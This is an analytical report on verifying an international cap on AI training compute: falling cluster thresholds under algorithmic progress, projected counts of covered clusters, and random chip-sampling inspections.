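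Any delay in setting up a factory register adds to the stock of unregistered chips that would have to be found. That stock has already grown from 20 million to about 53 million H100e in 2026. If production keeps growing 2.5-fold, waiting until the end of 2027 would add roughly 80 million more.

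## How far must the threshold fall as training methods improve?

MIRI chose its threshold of 16 H100e with the training methods of 2025 in mind. As methods improve, which researchers call algorithmic progress, developers need fewer FLOP to reach the same capability, so a cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model one year might be large enough a few years later. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

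The term covers better training data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the FLOP a developer needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the gain.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

One way to measure progress is to pick a test score, list the models that reached it, and see how quickly the smallest training run among them shrinks over time. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to training compute and release date. Both methods have little data to work with, because companies often keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a few years.

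OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as its GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with compute among GPT models and concluded that the compute needed for a given score had fallen two- to fivefold a year.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate. Across hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the FLOP needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It is also very uncertain. Epoch AI reports that, with updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

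### The falling threshold

Scher and colleagues infer from the threefold figure that the cluster threshold must also fall threefold each year to give the same assurance. A cluster a third as large performs a third as many operations in the same time, and a year later that is enough to train an equally capable model. As a formula:

threshold after t years = 16 H100e ÷ (annual reduction factor)^t

If the threshold falls threefold a year, it will be 5.3 H100e after one year and 1.8 after two. A single Nvidia B200, at 2.53 H100e, would count as a covered cluster after about 20 months, and a single H100 would count after two and a half years. Since an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, the threshold would reach the faster gaming computers after three and a half years and the slower ones after just over four and a half.

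Under MIRI's draft, countries have 120 days to register their clusters, and by the end of that period the equivalent threshold would already have fallen to about 11 H100e.

If the threshold stayed at 16 H100e, undeclared clusters could train equally capable models in less time each year. Sixteen H100e take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the draft bans training runs. With a year's improvement in methods, they could train an equally capable model in eight months, and with two years' improvement, in under three months. An owner who expected to get the new methods would do better to wait, because waiting a year and then training for eight months would finish four months sooner than starting at once.

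The limits on training would have to fall too. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would need to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year, or developers could train more capable models every year without breaking the ban.

### When the threshold reaches gaming computers

Clusters above 16 H100e belong mostly to companies, universities and governments, while gaming computers belong mostly to private individuals. Every 10 million high-end gaming cards, at a third of an H100e each, would add about 3.3 million H100e in up to 10 million homes. Ten million homes is 250 times the high estimate of 40,000 clusters for the end of 2025.

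No inspection agency could visit that many homes. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers by other means, and they call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable" in any case.

Counting in H100e probably overstates what one gaming computer can do. Gaming cards have much less memory than data center chips, which limits the size of the model they can train, and home internet connections are too slow for most methods of training a model across many computers. Better methods would make slow connections less of a barrier, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact year in which gaming computers become a problem.

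### Recent estimates are higher

Most newer estimates based on finished models exceed threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

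Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share methods and data but differ in size. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or almost sixfold, each year.

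This result depends on just 12 Llama models. The central estimate is fourfold, fivefold or 20-fold a year, depending on which family supplies k, and the full range is from no progress to 50-fold. Anson Ho, the lead author of both this paper and the 2024 one, has since raised the estimate again. Counting all stages of training, Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

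Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, found even faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the smallest training run that reached each of several scores on an index of ten tests. These runs shrank by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

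A few unusual models can distort this method. At one score level, it gives a reduction of almost 30,000-fold a year. A critic who replied to the post added that developers tune newer models to popular tests. The critic also said that many of these models score higher partly because they compute for longer before answering, and training compute doesn't include that extra computation. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low.

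The two also made similar forecasts for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025. Its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy 16 H100e for 7.6 years. Scher forecast that a developer could match it a year later with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic forecast 3 × 10^23. Sixteen H100e could complete the smaller run in about five months and the larger in about seven.

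Scher's figures measure catch-up, or how quickly developers can match existing models with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. But distillation requires an existing, more capable model, so it does not by itself extend the frontier.

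How fast the threshold should fall therefore depends on the purpose of the cap. To prevent hidden clusters from reproducing the best models that existed when the treaty began, the threshold would have to fall at the catch-up rate. MIRI mainly fears systems far more capable than any that exist now, and the rate at the frontier is a better guide for those.

### Do the gains apply to small clusters?

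The estimates above mostly assume that better methods save the same proportion of FLOP in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. In the smallest runs, even after adding estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate for the same period. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year.

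Most of the difference comes from two innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. One is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that total efficiency gains reached 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The two innovations account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

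Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found slow progress in small runs. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. The FLOP needed for a given score fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. They caution that some gains may appear only in larger runs.

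The falling cost of matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, supports the same conclusion. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while nanochat, a recent model, matches it for $73. The post attributes roughly 15-fold of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware and better use of it. That leaves about 40-fold for better algorithms and data, or about 1.7-fold a year.

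These results are less reassuring than they look, because the experiments used little compute even compared with what a cluster at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e can supply. Such a cluster can perform 10^16 FLOP, a size within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, in less than a second, and 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han's maximum, in about ten minutes. In nine and a half days it can reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the estimated gains are in the thousands. It is therefore large enough to have benefited from most of the measured progress.

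The estimate for larger runs is also uncertain, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 figure extends their trend to more than 100,000 times that much compute.

The table applies the falling-threshold formula to each estimate.

| Source of estimate | Annual reduction in FLOP | Time for 16 H100e to become 1 | Time to reach a high-end gaming card (1/3 H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
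| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57-fold | 6.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1-fold | 3.7 years | 5.2 years |
| The 2024 estimate, used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Scher, catch-up | 20-fold | 11 months | 1.3 years |

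### Would progress slow under a cap?

All these rates come from a period when training runs for notable models grew about fourfold a year. If much of the measured progress came from using the same few innovations in ever larger runs, progress would slow once a cap stopped that growth.

Gundlach and colleagues show how large this effect could be by comparing a series of increasingly large Transformer models with two baselines. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

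*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to use them. In that case, further improvements would add nothing under a cap. Actual progress depends less on scale, since even nanochat, which is very small, benefited from better algorithms and data.

A ban on large runs would also make new methods harder to discover. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Without large experiments, researchers would struggle to tell which ideas work. A commenter on the blog post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would never have happened if computing had not become cheaper.

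But progress would probably not stop when a treaty began. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret, and developers of hidden clusters could still benefit as those methods leaked. Gains from better data would also be hard to stop. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many data improvements simply by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

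*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automation could also speed up the search for better algorithms. A cap on training leaves existing models in use, some of which might be able to do AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

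Their draft tries to keep the threshold stable by restricting research directly. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Finding an unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence of banned research.

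If these restrictions cut progress to 1.2-fold a year, the threshold would take 15 years to fall from 16 H100e to 1. At 1.5-fold it would take about seven. Nobody has tried such a ban on AI research, and it would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Anyone can copy a training method, so a single secret discovery could spread to many hidden clusters.

### Sudden advances

Training methods also sometimes improve much faster than the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2024 paper that the Transformer cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. A similar advance today would immediately lower the equivalent threshold from 16 to 2.2 H100e.

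The Transformer's effect may have been much larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for 2017 training runs and cite a 60-fold figure from the same 2024 paper. A 60-fold advance would lower a threshold of 16 H100e to 0.27 H100e, less than the computing power of one high-end gaming card.

If training methods improved steadily, a monitoring body would have time to see that its threshold was becoming outdated, but a sudden advance might come without warning. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the monitoring body could lower the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

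Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more routine system in which experts run a broad set of tests on new models. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier ones, the experts could lower the threshold. Either process could change the rule quickly, but finding the newly covered clusters would take much longer.

For some advances, no cluster threshold would be low enough. Scher and colleagues worry about approaches other than deep learning, the basis of current AI, because they might need far less computation. One critic of the draft thinks superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100e can perform in less than two hours. Since nobody could enforce a limit that low, the critic argues that a treaty shouldn't depend on one.

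### Is 16 H100e already too low?

Other critics think that MIRI's threshold is far too strict. To match the largest training run of 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 H100e would need about 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1,000 in 8-bit. They argue that models of that size have not caused a catastrophe, so a treaty could safely allow larger undeclared clusters. One proposal is a threshold of 64 H100s. Even with methods ten times as efficient, a cluster of that size would take about 50 years to match the 2025 run in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 25 in 8-bit.

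MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* stresses that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would need. The draft agreement therefore bans training above a low threshold, 10^24 FLOP. Some near-frontier models in 2025 had used only a few times more, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Even without better training methods, sixteen H100e could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in six years.

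Scher and colleagues also want a buffer against progress in training methods, both before an agreement starts and after. The critics' proposal includes a buffer too, but methods would improve tenfold in only about two years if they improved threefold a year, and in one year at Ho's best guess of the rate.

Raising the threshold from 16 to 64 H100e would reduce the number of covered clusters by half to two-thirds, assuming the most plausible range of cluster sizes. But undeclared clusters would reach any given capability about 15 months sooner if training methods improve threefold a year, or three years sooner at Patel and Han's slower rate. Lowering the threshold from 16 to 8, which MIRI says might become necessary, would delay undeclared clusters from reaching a given capability by about seven and a half months at threefold a year, or 18 months at the slower rate.

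## How many chips and clusters would a cap cover after several years?

Growing chip production and better training methods both raise the number of covered clusters, and their effects multiply. If cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the number of covered clusters is proportional to the stock of chips divided by the threshold. That gives a simple formula:

covered clusters after t years = covered clusters today × (annual growth of the stock × annual reduction in FLOP)^t

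At their long-run rates, production grows 3.3-fold a year and training methods improve about threefold, which together multiply the count by about ten each year.

### Four cases

An agreement could stop both trends, either one, or neither. The table shows the number of covered clusters as a multiple of today's number.

| Case | Today | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
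| Production and progress both stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only production continues | 1 | 3.3 | 36 | 390 |
| Only algorithmic progress continues | 1 | 3 | 27 | 240 |
| Both continue | 1 | 10 | 970 | 95,000 |

(An illustration based on the formula, not a published estimate. It ignores chips that wear out.)

The last row is impossible in the later years. With 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, an exponent of 1 gives about 230,000 clusters above 16 H100e. Multiplying that by 95,000 would give 22 billion clusters, or nearly three per person on Earth.

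### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Money would run out first. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and says that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To expand production 3.3-fold a year, companies would therefore have to increase spending about 2.5-fold each year. After five years, annual spending would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy. If production grew 1.7-fold a year instead, annual spending would reach about $4 trillion, which is enormous but conceivable.

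If the threshold falls threefold a year, it also reaches 1 H100e, the compute of a single H100 chip, after two and a half years. Lowering it further adds mostly old chips and gaming computers, which the Pareto curve doesn't describe.

New chips may also go into larger sites instead of more sites, and how this affects the count depends on the threshold. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list, the number of sites with at least 100,000 H100e rose from five at the end of June 2025 to 25 a year later. The world's stock grew only about 2.7-fold in that time, so the count at this threshold rose faster than the formula predicts. But many of the 25 were existing sites that had expanded, and their expansion added nothing to the count at MIRI's threshold.

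The next table corrects for some of these problems. It uses the more plausible exponents of 0.5 to 0.8, which give 11,000 to 90,000 covered clusters at the end of 2026. In the table, production either grows 1.7-fold a year or stops, a fifth of the chips retire each year, and the threshold falls threefold a year but no lower than 1 H100e.

| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
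| Production and progress both stop | 9,000–72,000 | 6,000–46,000 | 4,000–29,000 |
| Only production continues | 20,000–170,000 | 62,000–510,000 | 180,000–1.5 million |
| Only algorithmic progress continues | 15,000–170,000 | 22,000–420,000 | 14,000–270,000 |
| Both continue | 35,000–400,000 | 250,000–4.7 million | 720,000–14 million |

(Also an illustration. It assumes that new clusters have the same mix of sizes as old ones.)

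These numbers are much lower but still uncertain. The numbers in the rows with continuing production are too high if most new chips go into existing clusters. They could be too low if single chips pass 16 H100e around 2028, because any office with one such chip would then have a covered cluster.

The third row rises and then falls because the threshold stops adding clusters once it reaches 1 H100e, while old chips keep wearing out. The table excludes gaming computers.

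With an exponent of 0.8, clusters above 16 H100e hold about 95% of the world's capacity. Lowering the threshold to 1 H100e would add only 2.4 million H100e but would multiply the number of clusters by nine. The size of a chip register therefore depends almost entirely on production, while the number of places to visit also depends on the threshold.

### Which input matters most?

The sensitivity test starts from a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, a threefold annual reduction in FLOP and an exponent of 0.8. With these values, the number of covered clusters grows sixfold in the first year. Each row changes only one of these three inputs.

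| Input | Range | Growth in covered clusters over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reduction in FLOP | 1.57-fold to 10-fold | 3.6-fold to 16-fold |
| Annual growth of the stock | 1.7-fold to 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold to 7.9-fold |
| Exponent | 0.5 to 1 | 4.3-fold to 7.5-fold |

In the first year, the rate of algorithmic progress matters most, mainly because researchers disagree widely about it, while estimates of production are closer together. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin.

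Over five years, production matters more than the falling threshold. Lowering the threshold from 16 to 1 H100e can multiply the number of clusters by four to nine at the plausible exponents, but there is no further increase after that. Production has no such limit, and the stock of chips would grow 17-fold at the slower rate and almost 90-fold if the current trend somehow continued.

The exponent has a modest effect on growth, but today's count is eight times higher with an exponent of 0.8 than with 0.5. A survey of small clusters would therefore improve the projection more than a better forecast of chip sales would.

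### A published forecast of model counts

Nobody has published a forecast of how many clusters a cap would cover, but there are forecasts of how many AI models will pass fixed FLOP thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made forecasts for two thresholds from government rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US export-control framework from January 2025 used 10^26.

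They projected the total computing power used for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers use 30–40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median results with 90% intervals.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
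|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models grows much more slowly than the computing power used to train them. The number above 10^25 FLOP rises 1.7-fold in 2026 and 1.4-fold in 2028, although computing power quadruples every year, because developers put most of the extra computing power into larger models. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute accounted for 90% of all training compute in the data.

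In that pattern, each tenfold range of model sizes gets about ten times as much total computing power as the range below it, so every range contains about the same number of models. When the largest models grow, they add a new range at the top, and the lower ranges change little. For clusters, this would correspond to an exponent close to zero.

Clusters are probably not that top-heavy, and the models may not be either. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Still, the forecast is a good reason to treat the simple formula's tenfold annual growth as an upper extreme.

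In the same forecast, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 24 models at the end of 2026 and 81 two years later. If the threshold instead fell to 10^25 FLOP over those two years, slightly faster than threefold a year, it would cover 165, about twice as many. The number of covered models would then grow about 2.6-fold a year.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. About 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, with no clear upward trend. A steady count would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but a rising threshold would not work for a cap, which is meant to keep the limit fixed or lower it even when developers want to use more compute.

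### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 models and another 22 that might belong on it, with the newest entries dating from mid-2025. The midpoint between the forecast's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. This is a weak test of the forecast because Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 such models when they published in April 2025.

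Only two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three, the low end of the forecast's interval for the end of 2025. No known training run has reached 10^27 FLOP. The median forecast was two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but the interval included zero.

There is no good count for 2026. Epoch AI says it has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, so the low numbers may reflect secrecy as much as slower growth. One of the forecast's inputs does look about right, since OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

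Kumar and Manning report that their method also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fall inside its 90% intervals. But they fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weak evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

A month later, Epoch AI used a different method and forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. For 2030 its median was 235, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The scenarios differ in how much companies invest in the largest training run, how many notable models they release, and how many of those are near the frontier. In early versions, the training runs for 2030 needed an unreasonable amount of electricity, so Epoch AI lowered its investment figures. A projection of clusters also needs to be adjusted for how much electricity they could plausibly get.

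### How long would the halt last?

A short halt would mostly cover clusters that already exist when it starts. After six months, the number of covered clusters would be about a tenth lower if both trends had stopped, and about two and a half times as high if neither had. Both changes are smaller than the eightfold uncertainty about today's number, so for a halt of that length, governments would gain more from finding existing clusters than from negotiating over future ones.

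After five years, the choice of which trends to stop matters far more. In the corrected table, the count is at least 200 times higher if both trends continue than if both stop. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

The two trends would also create different work for inspectors. If only production continued, most of the additional clusters would contain new chips, which inspectors could register at the factory. If only algorithmic progress continued, the additional clusters would be small sets of old chips whose owners had never had to declare them, so they would be much harder to deal with than the same number of clusters of new chips.

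An agreement that only limited the size of training runs would not directly stop either trend. Stopping chip production would keep the number of covered clusters from growing only if algorithmic progress also slowed a great deal. If production stopped and a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the number would stay level or fall as long as the FLOP needed for a given capability dropped by no more than 1.25-fold a year. A strict research ban that cut progress to 1.2-fold a year would be just enough. At the usual estimate of threefold a year, the number would keep rising, even with rapid wear, until the threshold had fallen to a single chip.

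The stock left at the end matters too, because it determines how quickly developers could resume. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. With those lifespans, a five-year halt in production would leave between 7 and 21 million of today's 53 million H100e.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit, but warns that developers who expected a fixed limit to expire could spend the time preparing. If a halt left chip factories running, they could prepare by buying chips. When the limit ended, they would have far more computing power than today and training methods that had improved for five years.

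## How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could enforce a cap by checking a random sample of registered chips, because even a small sample will probably include one of the chips used in a large violation. For a stock of 20 million chips, a 90% chance of detection takes between about 4,600 and 2.9 million checks a year, depending on how small a violation the inspectors want to catch.

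In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how such sampling could support rules on AI training. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives a simpler version of the formula. In both, an inspector picks serial numbers at random and the owner has to present those chips. The inspector then confirms each serial number, looks for signs of tampering and finds out what the owner used the chip for.

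### The sampling formula

Suppose the register lists N chips and a violation uses M of them. A single random check misses the violation with probability 1 − M/N. If inspectors make s independent checks, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − M/N)^s. For a detection probability of p, that chance has to equal 1 − p:

(1 − M/N)^s = 1 − p

Taking logarithms and solving for s gives the number of checks in one round. Multiplying by F, the number of rounds per year, gives Baker's formula:

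checks per year = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

If a violation uses 10,000 of 20 million chips, each random check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one of those 10,000. Inspectors would have to check about 4,600 chips (log(0.1) ÷ log(0.9995)) for a 90% chance of detecting the violation. The table assumes one round of checks a year.

| Chips in the violation (M) | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance | Share of the stock checked at 90% |
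|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 | 0.023% |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 | 0.23% |
| 100 | 460,000 | 920,000 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 2.9 million | 5.8 million | 14% |

When M is a small part of the stock, inspectors need about 2.3 × N ÷ M checks for a 90% chance. The share of the stock they must check is therefore about 2.3 ÷ M, however many chips exist. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks because it includes repeat checks of the same chip. Without repeats, the 2.9 million checks in the last row would fall to 2.7 million.

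Baker applied the formula to a stock of 2.5 billion chips, 125 times the number sold by the end of 2025. A 90% chance of detecting a serious violation takes 58,000 checks if the violation needs 100,000 chips for a year, and 580,000 if it needs 10,000. So few checks are enough because these violations are very large. Finding 16 chips in the same stock would take about 360 million checks a year.

The formula counts all chips equally, so violators could make detection harder by using fewer, more powerful chips. They could reach 1,000 H100e with only 395 of Nvidia's B200s, and inspectors who gave every chip the same chance of selection would need about 117,000 checks to find them instead of 46,000. Inspectors can correct for this by sampling chips in proportion to their H100e ratings, which makes a B200 about 2.5 times as likely to be picked as an H100. M and N then stand for H100e instead of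 chips. With the estimated stock of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, the numbers of checks in the table would be about 2.7 times as high.

Chip owners might also work together. Inspectors need only about 230 checks to find a 1,000-chip violation at one company with 100,000 chips. But if a hundred companies each contributed ten chips to a shared run, an audit of one company would probably miss it. Shavit therefore suggests that international inspectors treat all the world's chips as a single stock, as the table does.

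### Why the length of a run matters

One round a year is enough only if the evidence survives until inspectors arrive. A cluster of 1,000 H100e can reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. If the chips then returned to normal use and kept no trace of the run, inspectors would need a new round every 12 days. At 46,000 checks a round, that is about 1.4 million checks a year.

A violation with ten times as many chips is ten times easier to find in any one round, but the run also finishes ten times sooner, so inspectors need ten times as many rounds. The two effects cancel out:

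rounds per year = M × yearly FLOP per chip ÷ cap

checks per year = rounds per year × 2.3 × N ÷ M = 2.3 × N × yearly FLOP per chip ÷ cap

M cancels out, so the number of checks per year depends only on the cap and the stock's computing power. At 50% utilisation, one H100e performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a stock of 20 million could complete about 620,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP each year. Inspectors would need 2.3 checks for every possible run, which again gives 1.4 million checks. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they would need only about 14,000.

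Shavit's own estimates follow the same pattern. They assume 10 million chips, each with almost the same effective speed as an H100e at 50% utilisation, and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run | Checks per year |
|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM, from 2022) | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 77,200 |
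| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 6,020 |

For chips three times as fast, Shavit's estimate for the third row rises to 232,000 checks.

In Shavit's tests, using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long lowered a violator's chance of detection by less than 5%, because a longer run gives inspectors more rounds in which to find it. Shavit also proved that spreading a run of fixed size over more chips, each working for less time, can't lower the chance of detection.

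### What usage records add

Stored records let inspectors find evidence of a run after it has ended. In Shavit's design, the chips and their owners both keep records:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the part of the model that is in the chip's memory.
2. The firmware computes a hash of that copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and stores it where the owner can't change it. The owner keeps the copy itself.
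3. For every training run, the owner also saves a transcript with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. When inspectors sample the chip, they read the hash and ask for the matching transcript.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is genuine. Inspectors see the result without seeing the model or the data.

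A single chip with a hash from a forbidden run would expose the run. The next table shows how much this could help inspectors with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and 20 million H100e, assuming every chip used in a run keeps usable evidence for a year.

| H100e used in the run | Length of run | Checks per year without records | Checks per year with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.4 million | 4,600 |
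| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.4 million | 46,000 |
| 100 | 117 days | 1.4 million | 460,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |

(For a 90% chance of detection, with one round a year, or one every two years in the last row.)

Records help most against fast runs on large clusters and barely help against slow runs on few chips, because those are still going when inspectors arrive. Inspectors can't know which kind of violation to expect, so the worst case remains about 1.4 million checks a year. Keeping records for three years and spreading one round of inspections over that time would cut the worst case for a one-year run to about 480,000 checks a year, but inspectors might then discover the run years too late.

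The table also assumes that every chip in the run has recorded at least one snapshot. In Shavit's example, each chip records one every ten days on average. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so it would produce only about 1,170 snapshots, however many chips the owner uses. If 10,000 chips did the run in 28 hours, about 1,100 of them would hold evidence, and inspectors would need about 42,000 checks instead of 4,600. More frequent snapshots would reduce the number of checks, but each one briefly stops the chip and may hold up all the others in the run.

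Snapshots taken early in a run don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's figures therefore guarantee detection only for runs at least twice the chosen limit. To guarantee catching runs at the cap, inspectors would have to set that limit at half the cap, which would double the number of checks.

Owners could face a considerable burden because they would have to keep transcripts even for small permitted runs. A fragment of a model doesn't show how much training came before it. Each intermediate version of a large model can take terabytes to store. Shavit expects the costs to grow in line with the amount of computing, and notes that owners would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

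### How fast the workload grows

The number of checks, like the count of covered clusters, rises as the chip stock grows and the threshold falls. At the long-run rates, it grows about tenfold a year, from 46,000 checks for a 1,000-chip violation at the end of 2025 to about 460,000 a year later and 4.5 million after two years. The yearly total for a cap in FLOP grows at the same rate if the cap falls threefold a year. If chip sales grow at their slower recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the workload would still rise 7.5-fold a year.

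At MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e, sampling would soon save very little work. Counting each H100e as one chip and never drawing the same chip twice, inspectors would start by checking 13% of the stock each round. After one year, the threshold would fall to 5.3 H100e and they would have to check 35%. They would have to check 73% after two years, and 90% once a single H100 counted as a violation.

Shavit also expected the number of checks to rise as chips and methods improved, but argued that the most worrying runs would be the largest of their time, which a small sample could still catch. That may be true for a regulator who tracks the largest runs at any given time, but under a cap, the runs inspectors must find become a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity.

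### What sampling cannot do

A random sample can only include chips that are on the register. If the chips smuggled into China were unregistered, for example, no number of random checks would find them.

Inspectors also need access at times the owner can't predict, because an owner with enough notice could return diverted chips to their racks for the visit. Baker suggests short-notice visits at random times, with inspectors watching the exits so that nobody can move chips from room to room ahead of them. Data centers would also have to keep chips for a minimum period after delivery. Otherwise, an owner could claim to have just shipped out whichever chips the inspectors asked for.

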